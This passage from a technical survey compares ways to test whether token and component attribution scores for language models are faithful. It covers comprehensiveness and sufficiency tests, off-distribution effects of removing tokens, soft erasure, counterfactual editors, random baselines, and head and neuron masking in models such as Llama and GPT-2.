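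Curves use only the order of the scores, not their size. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* attributes its own method's weaker insertion results to this. The method gives many words similar scores, so a little noise can swap their order, and a ranking test penalises these swaps even when the scores barely differ.

### Two tests on the same facts

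Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat with the factual prompts of Known_1000 and with indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. After removing tokens, they joined the remaining ones into a new prompt. They compared DePass with six methods, three based on gradients and three on attention. DePass had clearly higher comprehensiveness on both sets. The methods scored similarly on sufficiency, with the attention methods slightly ahead.

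Hong and colleagues suggest that keeping the top tokens gives similar results across methods because most methods find the key tokens. Their figures for the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat suggest another reason. Keeping the top 30% of tokens reduced the probability by 93.9%, and even keeping the top 90% reduced it by 43.5%. On a short factual prompt, keeping 90% removes only about one token. But "Audible.com is owned by" may stop working as a prompt without "by", although "by" gives no information about the owner. Keeping only a few tokens therefore removes most of the probability whichever method chose them, so the methods get similar scores.

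Jantsch and colleagues left the tokens in place but replaced their starting vectors with zeros. For film reviews and reading comprehension, they zeroed only vectors within the review or passage, so the instructions and the question stayed intact. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the factual prompts and the reviews.

| Method | Facts: disruption | Facts: recovery | Facts: total | Reviews: disruption | Reviews: recovery | Reviews: total |
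|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 5.79 | 33.88 | 28.09 | 69.34 | 99.51 | 30.17 |
| Last-layer attention | 5.26 | 24.83 | 19.57 | 79.68 | 91.57 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 6.57 | 25.78 | 19.21 | 79.89 | 91.42 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 9.17 | 25.45 | 16.28 | 85.49 | 69.65 | −15.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.92 | 24.49 | 14.57 | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 |
| Random | 14.22 | 22.78 | 8.56 | 84.44 | 85.93 | 1.49 |

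The total for random scores should be near zero, because removing a random third of the words leaves the same kind of text as keeping a random two-thirds. The total of 8.56 on facts probably comes from short prompts. If the recovery average includes the complete prompt and the disruption average includes the blank one, those two points strongly affect the averages when a prompt has only about a dozen tokens. A method's lead over random scores is therefore more informative than its total.

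On facts, the two studies agree that keeping tokens is again a poor way to tell most methods apart. Every method in the table except LTP recovers only about two or three points more than random scores do. The studies disagree about removing tokens, where Hong and colleagues found that DePass did better than the attention methods and Jantsch and colleagues found that it did worse.

The results depend heavily on the model. Jantsch and colleagues ran the factual test on several other models, and DePass's totals ranged from first place to below chance.

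| Model | Random | Last-layer attention | DePass | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.56 | 19.57 | 16.28 | 28.09 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.47 | 22.32 | 18.74 | 28.81 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.71 | 22.61 | 27.89 | 36.07 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8.12 | 14.79 | 20.50 | 15.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.79 | 21.55 | 8.24 | 31.03 |

But the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama-2-7b-chat on the same collection of facts. Hong and colleagues report that DePass produced the sharper fall. Jantsch and colleagues found larger falls with the attention methods, measuring a disruption of 7.55 for DePass, 6.53 for last-layer attention and 5.97 for mean attention.

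One possible explanation is the way tokens are removed. Joining the remaining words shifts their positions, while zeroing leaves gaps that did not occur in training, and either can put the input off-distribution. Another is the start-of-text marker, which attention heads often weight heavily. In Hong and colleagues' scores for "The capital of France is", last-layer attention assigns the marker 0.28 and no other token more than 0.15. Jantsch and colleagues excluded special tokens from the factual test. If Hong and colleagues' test included the marker, the first removal under the attention methods would have been wasted on it.

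On film reviews, removing the words DePass ranked highest did about as much damage as removing random words, but keeping them preserved 16 points less than keeping random words. Jantsch and colleagues argue that tracing routing lets LTP gather evidence from many words. DePass doesn't trace routing, but this can explain only part of its result, because a version of LTP that follows only content paths still scored 27.44, compared with 38.26 for the standard version in the same series. DePass's rule for dividing up neuron activations may also contribute.

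LTP's lead on reviews also depends on the model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, mean attention scored 31.85 and LTP scored 26.32. On reading comprehension, where the answer is usually a phrase in the passage, mean attention came close to LTP even on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring 72.40 to LTP's 74.78. These results can help in choosing a method for a particular model and task, but they don't support a general ranking.

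### Explaining a logit, testing a probability

DePass and LTP both explain the answer's logit, but the tests above measure its probability. The difference can change which tokens matter. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, the gradients for an answer $y$ are

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y\,\nabla \log p_y$$

A word that raises every logit by the same amount gets a positive score for the logit of "Paris" but a score of zero for its probability, because the softmax cancels equal changes to all logits. "Capital" may partly have this effect, since DePass gave it a high score for "known" as well as for "Paris".

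In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much the choice of score affects the ranking of prompt tokens. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the open model OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 factual questions, explained the same generated tokens through three different scores, and compared the resulting rankings.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
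|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The two versions of Integrated Gradients in the last row can differ even though a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. At any single point, the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_y$, so they rank the tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, and $p_y$ changes along it, so the probability version gives more weight to the parts where the answer is already likely.

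Nguyen proposes that a test should measure the same quantity that the scores explain. By that rule, a test of DePass or LTP should track the logit. Otherwise it may penalise scores that explain the logit correctly but don't predict changes in probability. But many users care about the probability. Jantsch and colleagues chose the logit because the gradient through the final softmax nearly vanishes when the model is confident, and they acknowledge that this choice misses anything that makes the answer more likely by lowering the logits of other answers.

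### Explaining a whole answer

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so the tester must decide whether to score generated tokens as well as the prompt. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." If every earlier token is scored, "noir" depends heavily on "Le chien est", which shows that an adjective should come next. If only the prompt is scored, "black" gets the highest score.

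Both results are valid answers to different questions. In the experiment on 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen kept the generated words in place but made them ineligible for credit, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.63). Concluding that the prompt didn't matter because generated words received most of the credit is a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, someone investigating a false statement in a summary might wrongly rule out the source document as its origin.

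The test should remove only tokens that were eligible for attribution, so if only the prompt was eligible, the generated words should stay in place. For a whole answer, the tester should measure the probability of the original text, because generating a new answer would test something else. Nguyen ran a matching test with all earlier tokens eligible, and Integrated Gradients beat random orderings on 91% of targets for deletion and 78% for insertion. How closely the scores added up to the output was at most a weak predictor of these results, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

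Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, build the whole answer into the score itself:

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{-i})}$$

Here $y$ is the complete response and $x_{-i}$ is the prompt with token $i$ unknown. The denominator is the average probability of the response over every token in the vocabulary at that position, with each token weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. If the response has a probability of 0.8 with "France" and 0.1 on average over the possible tokens, the score is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. A negative score means the response would have been more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position.

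Shilpika and colleagues compared this score with five other methods on deletion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change, so unlike the other three it tests the size of the scores. Their method was the best or close to it in most cases. This is modest evidence because they used seven prompts and no model above about 1.7 billion parameters, and because their deletion test replaces tokens, which is close to what their own score measures.

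Longer answers make the measurement less sensitive. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, tested attribution on models that read an image and a question and then write out their reasoning. They measured the average likelihood per token of the original response:

$$f = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid \tilde x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered input and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Averaging lets long and short responses share a scale, but it can hide a large effect on a few tokens. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and removing some evidence cuts five of them to 0.01. The whole response is now about six billion times less likely, but $f$ only falls from 0.90 to 0.72. The earlier words also stay in place, so if the response has already named the object in the image, later mentions remain easy to predict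 without it.

Yuan and colleagues compared their method, VTRACE, with seven others on six sets of visual questions. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE raised the average insertion AUC by 7.1% and cut the deletion AUC by 18.0%. But VTRACE balances image against text by masking each and measuring how much the response's likelihood falls, which is nearly what the test measures. Ranking image tokens alone avoids this problem, because the balancing step doesn't change their order. In that comparison, VTRACE still led on MMStar, one of the six sets, with an insertion AUC of 0.600 against 0.563 for the next best method.

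HETA came last of the eight methods in that image-only comparison, on both insertion and deletion. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, where the target was the first token of the answer, the method came first on all five perturbation measures. The two tests used different models and inputs as well as different targets, so we can't tell which difference changed the ranking, but a method that leads on single tokens won't necessarily lead on long responses.

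A tester who can't see a model's probabilities has to generate a new answer and compare it with the old one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* does this with biographies, using a separate model to judge whether the new text still implies the original sentence. Removing source sentences had a limited effect for every attribution method, because the model could write plausible text from memory. A small effect may therefore mean that the wrong sentence scored highest, or that the model could have produced the statement without any source.

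## When the perturbation itself distorts a token test

Removing words from a prompt can make it unlike the text the model was trained on, and the output may then change no matter which words were removed. If deleting "of" from "The capital of France is" makes "Paris" less likely, the model may have relied on "of", or it may handle ungrammatical sentences badly. Tests that keep only a few words have the same problem.

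Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. For one trained model, they argue, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the fall. A model that had seen such text in training might have responded differently, but it would be a different model. Their own objection is that people expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from data, while on off-distribution inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the model's random initial weights.

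Suppose a classifier is trained to label single words as positive or negative, and a tester measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared in training. Every test then compares a word with the same blank input, for which the model was never trained to give any particular output. If the model happens to give the blank a 90% chance of being positive, masking "good" would hardly change the output and masking "bad" would change it a lot, although the model may have learned both words equally well.

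Some ways of removing a token reduce a model's accuracy less than others. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa models that they had trained to classify text. They removed the same random tokens with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy fell least when they substituted the mask token, which was used in both models' original training, or blocked attention to the removed token. Setting the token's vector to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than substituting the mask token. Averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it sounds more natural.

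### Training the model on damaged text

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to train the model on damaged text as well. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but is missing most of its tokens, which are removed at random. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of removing a word almost disappeared.

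It also changed which methods looked faithful. The table gives sufficiency on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Sufficiency is measured here as the fall in the probability of the original prediction, in percentage points, so lower is better. Random search tries up to 1,000 random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best sufficiency. Anchors and gradient search use more directed searches to find a good set.

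| Method | Standard model | Model trained on damaged text |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Gradient search | 17.6 | 34.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

LIME moves from fourth place to second, and gradient search drops from third to last. The most worrying result is in the first row, where blind search on the standard model found small sets of words that left the model slightly more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is easy with off-distribution inputs because more of them push the model's confidence to an extreme. A good sufficiency score on a standard model can therefore come from a fragment that just happens to produce high confidence.

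The remedy works best for someone who plans to use the retrained model. It is less informative about a model that already exists, because the retrained model may rely on different words.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it only for testing. It responds to ROAR, an earlier method that removes the features an attribution method ranks highest, retrains the model on what is left and measures its accuracy. ROAR needs a new model for every attribution method it tests, and the pattern of removed features can itself reveal the right label. F-Fidelity avoids both problems by fine-tuning once, with up to a fraction $\beta$ of the input removed at random.

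The test then stays within that limit. Instead of removing all of the $s$ top-ranked tokens, it removes a random share of them:

$$\alpha = \min\Big(\alpha_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta t}{s}\Big)$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens in the text and $\alpha_{\text{orig}}$ is the share the tester wanted to remove. In a text of 100 tokens with $\beta = 0.1$, a tester who wants to remove half of the top 40 would remove 10 tokens instead of 20. The cap has a cost when evidence is repeated. If a review contains 20 words of praise, removing 10 may change nothing even though the method ranked all 20 correctly.

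To check their metric, F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a set of attribution scores. A good metric should rank the noisier versions lower. On one image task, the correlation between noise and measured damage should have been −1. Plain removal gave +0.81 and ROAR gave +0.99, so both tended to rank the noisier explanations higher. F-Fidelity gave −0.60.

But plain removal needed almost no repair on text. With an LSTM, an older kind of language network, it recovered the order of the noisy versions almost perfectly on film-review sentences and yes/no questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that simpler metrics are preferable where models tolerate missing words, as many text models do. They suggest checking for this tolerance first by measuring accuracy as more of the input is masked. Their ranking test is fairly easy, though, because the noise rose in steps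 of 20 percentage points, and two competing attribution methods may differ by much less than that.

### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the model alone and remove less of each token. Their soft erasure sets random entries of a token's vector to zero, in proportion to the token's score:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

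Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$, and $e_i$ is a list of zeros and ones of the same length. Each entry of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$. In the sufficiency test, $q_i$ equals the token's score $a_i$, so a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its entries. In the comprehensiveness test, $q_i$ is $1-a_i$, so the same token keeps about 20%.

Both results are then measured against the effect of a blank input. Let $d$ be the fall in the answer's probability after soft erasure (counting a rise as zero), and let $d_0$ be the fall when every vector is zero. The two metrics simplify to

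$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{keep}}}{d_0}$$

and higher is better for both. Because they use the size of every score, two methods that pick the same top words can get different results. The tester also doesn't have to choose how many tokens count as the top.

To compare these metrics with the usual ones, Zhao and Aletras used a measure from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a metric $F$ prefers explanation $u$ to explanation $v$ when $u$ really is the more faithful:

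$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Nobody knows which explanation is more faithful, so in practice $u$ comes from an attribution method and $v$ is a random explanation. Across four classification tasks and five attribution methods, soft erasure raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

These figures are low, since choosing at random would score 0.5 if there were no ties. Ties count against a metric here, which may explain some of the shortfall. Even so, the better of the two soft metrics is little better than chance on average, and its score ranges from 0.406 to 0.649 across tasks. The measure also relies on the assumption that attribution methods beat random scores, which is one of the things a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

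Soft erasure may not keep inputs on-distribution either, because a vector with half its entries set to zero does not occur in training.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

Another flaw of soft erasure is that a method can score almost perfectly on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness without distinguishing any token from any other. Suppose a method gives every token a score of 0.99. The sufficiency test keeps nearly all of the text, so the prediction is preserved, while the comprehensiveness test removes nearly all of it, so the prediction is lost.

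Huang and Chan, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a milder form of this in practice. They used a later version of the metrics that keeps or blanks each token's whole vector, with the score as the probability of keeping it, so the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. This version also measures the change in the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary instead of one answer's probability. On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores also had the second-highest soft sufficiency of the eight methods, 0.132 against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. Huang and Chan's own gradient method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest, 0.138, and kept 62 words.

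Their correction raises each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the mean equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. A power above 1 shrinks scores that lie between 0 and 1, and a power below 1 enlarges them. Neither changes their order. In this invented example, two methods score the same three tokens and the target is 0.3.

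| Token | Method A | A with $\alpha = 2$ | Method B | B with $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| capital | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| is | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Expected words kept | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Before the correction, method A keeps four times as many words as method B, although both rank the tokens in the same order. Afterwards, both keep 0.9 words on average. Their results can still differ, because A keeps "France" 64% of the time and B keeps it 50% of the time. The tester repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the curve.

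The correction depends on the scale of the scores, which is often arbitrary. Halving all of method A's scores wouldn't change the tokens' order or the ratios between their scores. But reaching the target would then take a power of about 0.8, and the corrected scores would be 0.48, 0.33 and 0.09, so "France" would survive 48% of the time instead of 64%. Most attribution methods don't produce numbers between 0 and 1, so their scores have to be rescaled first, and the choice of rescaling can affect the result.

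Huang and Chan applied the corrected metrics to two models and five datasets. No method clearly led on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the best average for both models, but for Llama this depended on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919 on Llama, including 2.398 on BoolQ. Without BoolQ, its average falls to 0.55, slightly below raw attention at 0.57.

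A value above 1 means that blanking some of the tokens changed the output more than blanking all of them. On BoolQ, even random attribution scores reached 1.888. This looks like the distortion that soft metrics were meant to avoid, and its return isn't surprising, since every trial in this version of the test blanks out whole tokens.

Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, that is, when it covered more than half the text. Huang and Chan give two possible reasons and can't tell which is right. The models may need a lot of context to do these tasks at all, or the methods may put the most important words in the wrong order.

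### Fixed and recomputed attention

Blanking a token can change both where attention heads attend and what they copy. Huang and Chan separate these effects by running the test in two ways. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text. With fixed routing, it reuses the weights from the original run, so mainly the content of the tokens changes.

Dynamic and fixed routing can give different answers about the same word. In the earlier example with John and Mary, removing the second "John" lowers the head's contribution by 2 under dynamic routing but doesn't change it under fixed routing. Fixed routing is the natural test for DePass and other methods that freeze attention. Users who want to know what would happen if a word were missing need dynamic routing.

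With fixed routing, Llama's comprehensiveness values on BoolQ fell from 1.56–2.40 to 0.57–0.70, so most of the excess seems to have come from heads shifting their attention to other tokens when some were missing. But fixed routing also introduces distortions, because it applies attention weights from one text to the vectors of another. On short film reviews with the second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fixing the weights raised the value for random scores from 0.466 to 1.031.

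### Replacing words with other words

A tester can also keep the text natural by changing words instead of removing them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, train a second language model, the editor, to do this. They train it to restore texts with 5–50% of their tokens masked, given the right label. In the test, they give it the wrong label, so it fills the gaps with words that fit that label.

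1. The attribution method ranks the tokens, and the tester masks the top 10%.
2. The editor fills the gaps, aiming for the model's second choice of label.
3. If the model's prediction flips, the test ends. Otherwise the tester masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

The result is the average percentage of tokens masked. Lower is better, because a method that finds the words the model relied on should let the editor flip the prediction with fewer changes.

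Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how unnatural each kind of edited text was for the model under test, Google's Gemma-2b. They counted a text as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the off-distribution rates for short film reviews when a gradient method chose which tokens to edit.

| Way of changing the tokens | Fine-tuned on the task | General instruction-tuned version |
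|---|---|---|
| Editor (three versions) | 0.4–1.1% | 1.4–8.3% |
| Deleting tokens | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Blocking attention to them | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |

This may explain why Zheng and colleagues found so little to repair on text. They too used models trained for the task, and here the fine-tuned model hardly reacted to any kind of damage. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to the models most people use, treated masked text as abnormal almost every time. Mask tokens were among the least disruptive options for BERT, so a removal method that suits one kind of model can be a poor choice for another. However, the measurement relies on the model's own estimate of what is likely, and fine-tuning may have made that estimate less sensitive without making the damaged text any more natural.

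The choice of replacement also affected which attribution methods ranked highest. All the ways of changing tokens produced similar rankings for the fine-tuned model, but only the three editors produced closely matching rankings for the instruction-tuned model.

With the editors, the attribution methods did much worse on the instruction-tuned model than on the fine-tuned one. On short reviews, the best method for the fine-tuned model needed about 33% of the tokens masked, compared with 44–46% for random scores. The best method for the instruction-tuned model needed about 41%, compared with 44–45% for random scores. Integrated Gradients was about as good as random on short reviews for both models. On news topics, no method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-tuned model.

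The weak point of this design is the editor, which can write "terrible" into almost any gap in a film review. A flipped prediction may therefore show that the new word has a strong effect, but give little evidence about the word it replaced. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may learn to exploit the model's shortcuts. Their test covers only classification, where the editor has a clear second label to aim for.

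Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, run a multilingual model on a sentence and its translation, match up the words, and check whether the scores agree. Both inputs are complete, natural sentences. The results varied widely, even within one method. Input×Gradient produces a number for every entry of a token's vector, and scoring the token by the length of the vector these numbers form gave a correlation of 0.72, while averaging them gave 0.06. But agreement between languages measures consistency, and a method can be consistently wrong and still probably do well on this test, for example by always giving the highest scores to the longest nouns.

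### Comparing each explanation with random tokens

If damage to the text is unavoidable, the tester can make sure that all the explanations suffer it equally. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the top-ranked tokens with random sets of the same size, removing or replacing the rest of the text in the same way each time. They first measure how much of the prediction survives when only the chosen tokens $r$ remain:

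$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(x^r)$ is the score when only the chosen tokens are kept, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score on an empty input. Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive with a score of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50. The retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79.

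On its own, 0.79 could be good or bad, so the tester repeats the measurement with 50 random sets of tokens and counts how many the explanation beats. If it beats 46, its win rate is 92%. This is still weak evidence for one sentence, because the paper's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.098. The method is more useful for averages over many texts.

Basu and Chakraborty keep the top 20% of tokens and run every comparison in two ways. Deletion removes the other tokens. Retrieval infill replaces them with passages from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that would give away the label. They test attention and gradient scores on seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English datasets and sentiment data in six other languages. The table shows some of the win rates. The sentence pairs come from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have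 highlighted the words that justify each answer.

| Model and task | Scores | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, sentence pairs | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sentence pairs | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentence pairs | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

Attention and gradients appear about equally faithful for Llama on sentence pairs under deletion, but gradients win twice as often under infill. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two tests as strong evidence and a gap as a measure of uncertainty. The 44-point gap in the first row is extreme, however. The median difference across 21 comparisons on short texts was only 1.7 points in favour of deletion.

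A low win rate with infill is also ambiguous. The borrowed passages can contain evidence of their own, such as "slow" in a film review, which may outweigh the kept words even if those words drove the original prediction.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English settings had win rates below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call anti-faithful. ERASER's scores would not have revealed this because they have no random baseline. Fourteen of the 18 settings used gradient scores. In some film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B's gradient scores were highest for "a" and low for words like "gorgeous". But only two of the 18 had win rates below 40%, and half were between 45% and 50%. The published confidence intervals extend up to about five points either side, so many of these settings may be no worse than chance.

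Random baselines don't fully cancel the distortion either. In a small check on GPT-2, attention beat the random baseline 59.8% of the time when the testers deleted tokens and 12.9% when they masked them. If masking had affected attention and the baseline equally, the win rate should have moved towards 50%. One possible reason it didn't is that the masked prompts often produced identical outputs, and the test counts ties as losses for attention.

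Other settings matter as much as the choice between deletion and infill. Rewording the prompt changed the win rate of GPT-2's gradient scores on sentence pairs from 14.7% to 68.6%. On German text, gradients beat attention when the test kept 10% of the tokens but lost to it when the test kept 50%. The paper also gives conflicting figures for GPT-2's attention scores on French with 20% of the tokens kept, reporting 15.8% in the main results and 49.0% in the check on how many tokens to keep.

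Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with the words that people had highlighted in e-SNLI. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models they checked, which supports treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties. The GPT-2 result adds little support because, with the standard prompt, the model got 31% of the sentence pairs right, about what guessing among three answers would give. There was therefore no reason to expect its answers to depend on the words that justify the right answer.

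Because so many metrics disagree, it would help to test them on explanations whose quality is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, do this by editing models. They keep the idea of diagnosticity but drop the assumption that any method beats random scores. The edit gives them a better reason to call one explanation more faithful than another. Their approach also covers explanations written in words. If a model's answer that Rihanna is not a researcher is based on her being a singer, an explanation that cites her album sales is unfaithful, and a good metric should give it a low score. According to Basu and Chakraborty's account of the results, no single metric worked across all tasks. A metric that has proved reliable on film reviews therefore needs checking again before anyone uses it to rank methods on another task.

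## Masking attention heads and neurons

Researchers test component scores much as they test token scores. They rank the attention heads or neurons, switch off those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and measure how well the model still does the task. Switching off the top k components tests comprehensiveness, and switching off the bottom k tests sufficiency, because only the higher-ranked components remain. The prompt stays intact, but later layers receive vectors that earlier layers would not normally produce, so the off-distribution problem now occurs inside the model.

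Hong and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, using IOI and CounterFact, a set of factual-recall questions. They masked a head by setting its output matrix to zero and a neuron by setting its activation to zero. They compared DePass with ranking components by the norm (length) of their output vectors, by the size of their activations (for neurons only), and by attribution patching, which here multiplies the activation by its gradient. The first two methods do not depend on the answer, so they would rank components identically whether explaining why the model predicted "Paris" or why it considered "known". Accuracy fell more sharply when they masked the top components in DePass's ranking than with the other rankings, and held up better when they masked the bottom ones.

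Accuracy is a coarse measure, since an answer whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 may still rank first. The meaning of high accuracy after bottom-k masking also depends on whether components are ranked by signed or absolute score. A signed ranking puts the components that push hardest against the answer at the bottom, and masking them can help the model. Hong and colleagues therefore also ranked components by absolute score, which puts those with little effect in either direction at the bottom.

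### What the replacement removes

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that projects differ in whether they replace a component's value with zero, its mean over a dataset or its value on a different input.

Suppose a head adds 7 to the logit of "Paris" on the prompt "The capital of France is". The head adds 4 on any text, 1 more when the prompt asks for a capital, and 2 more when the country is France.

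| Replacement value | Head's contribution afterwards | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 7 |
| Mean over ordinary text | about 4 | about 3 |
| Mean over prompts about many capitals | about 5 | about 2 |
| Value on "The capital of Italy is" | 5 | 2 |

Each fall correctly measures a different effect. Zeroing gives the head credit for a constant that later layers may depend on but that carries no information about the prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. But a mean can be unnatural too. A neuron that is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, a value it never takes.

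Zhang and Nanda prefer values from another input because these avoid this problem. Their evidence comes from the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where "name mover" heads copy the name they attend to into the answer. On normal prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When they instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked normally, except that they now picked "John". Restoring the heads that steer the name movers then brought back the whole logit difference after the replacement, but only about half of it after the noise. Zhang and Nanda think that zeros and means could cause similar trouble, but they did not test them here.

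Patching misses whatever the two prompts share, so the choice of counterfactual prompt limits which heads a researcher can find. Changing the second "John" revealed few of the three name movers, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three under almost every variant of the method. A head that patching misses with one counterfactual prompt may therefore still be essential to the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six design choices in an ablation and argues that published evaluations of circuits are sensitive to each one.

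### Zeroing components in Llama-3.1-8B

Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on heads and neurons by masking them with zeros, using the same disruption and recovery scores as in their token test. Of the methods compared with LTP, "attention only" ranks heads by the size of their activations, and "neurons only" does the same for neurons.

| Method | Facts: disruption | Facts: recovery | Facts: total | IOI: disruption | IOI: recovery | IOI: total |
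|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.77 | 27.55 | 7.78 | 21.85 | 27.54 | 5.69 |
| Neurons only | 0.37 | 27.58 | 27.21 | 0.87 | 27.53 | 26.66 |
| Plain gradient | 0.28 | 27.62 | 27.34 | 0.00 | 30.95 | 30.95 |
| Norm | 0.06 | 67.25 | 67.19 | 0.01 | 65.02 | 65.01 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00 | 81.39 | 81.39 | 0.00 | 84.39 | 84.39 |
| Attention only | 0.66 | 93.43 | 92.77 | 0.15 | 93.07 | 92.92 |
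| LTP | 0.00 | 123.50 | 123.50 | 0.00 | 86.87 | 86.87 |

The disruption columns are nearly useless for comparing methods. Every method except random selection scores below 1, including the norm, which does not depend on the answer. The plain gradient scores 0.28 on facts, even though restoring components in its order works no better than restoring them at random. Masking components in ranked order probably breaks the model immediately whenever a few indispensable ones are near the top. In GPT-2, for example, the first MLP block strongly affects the output whatever the task. The totals are therefore almost entirely recovery scores.

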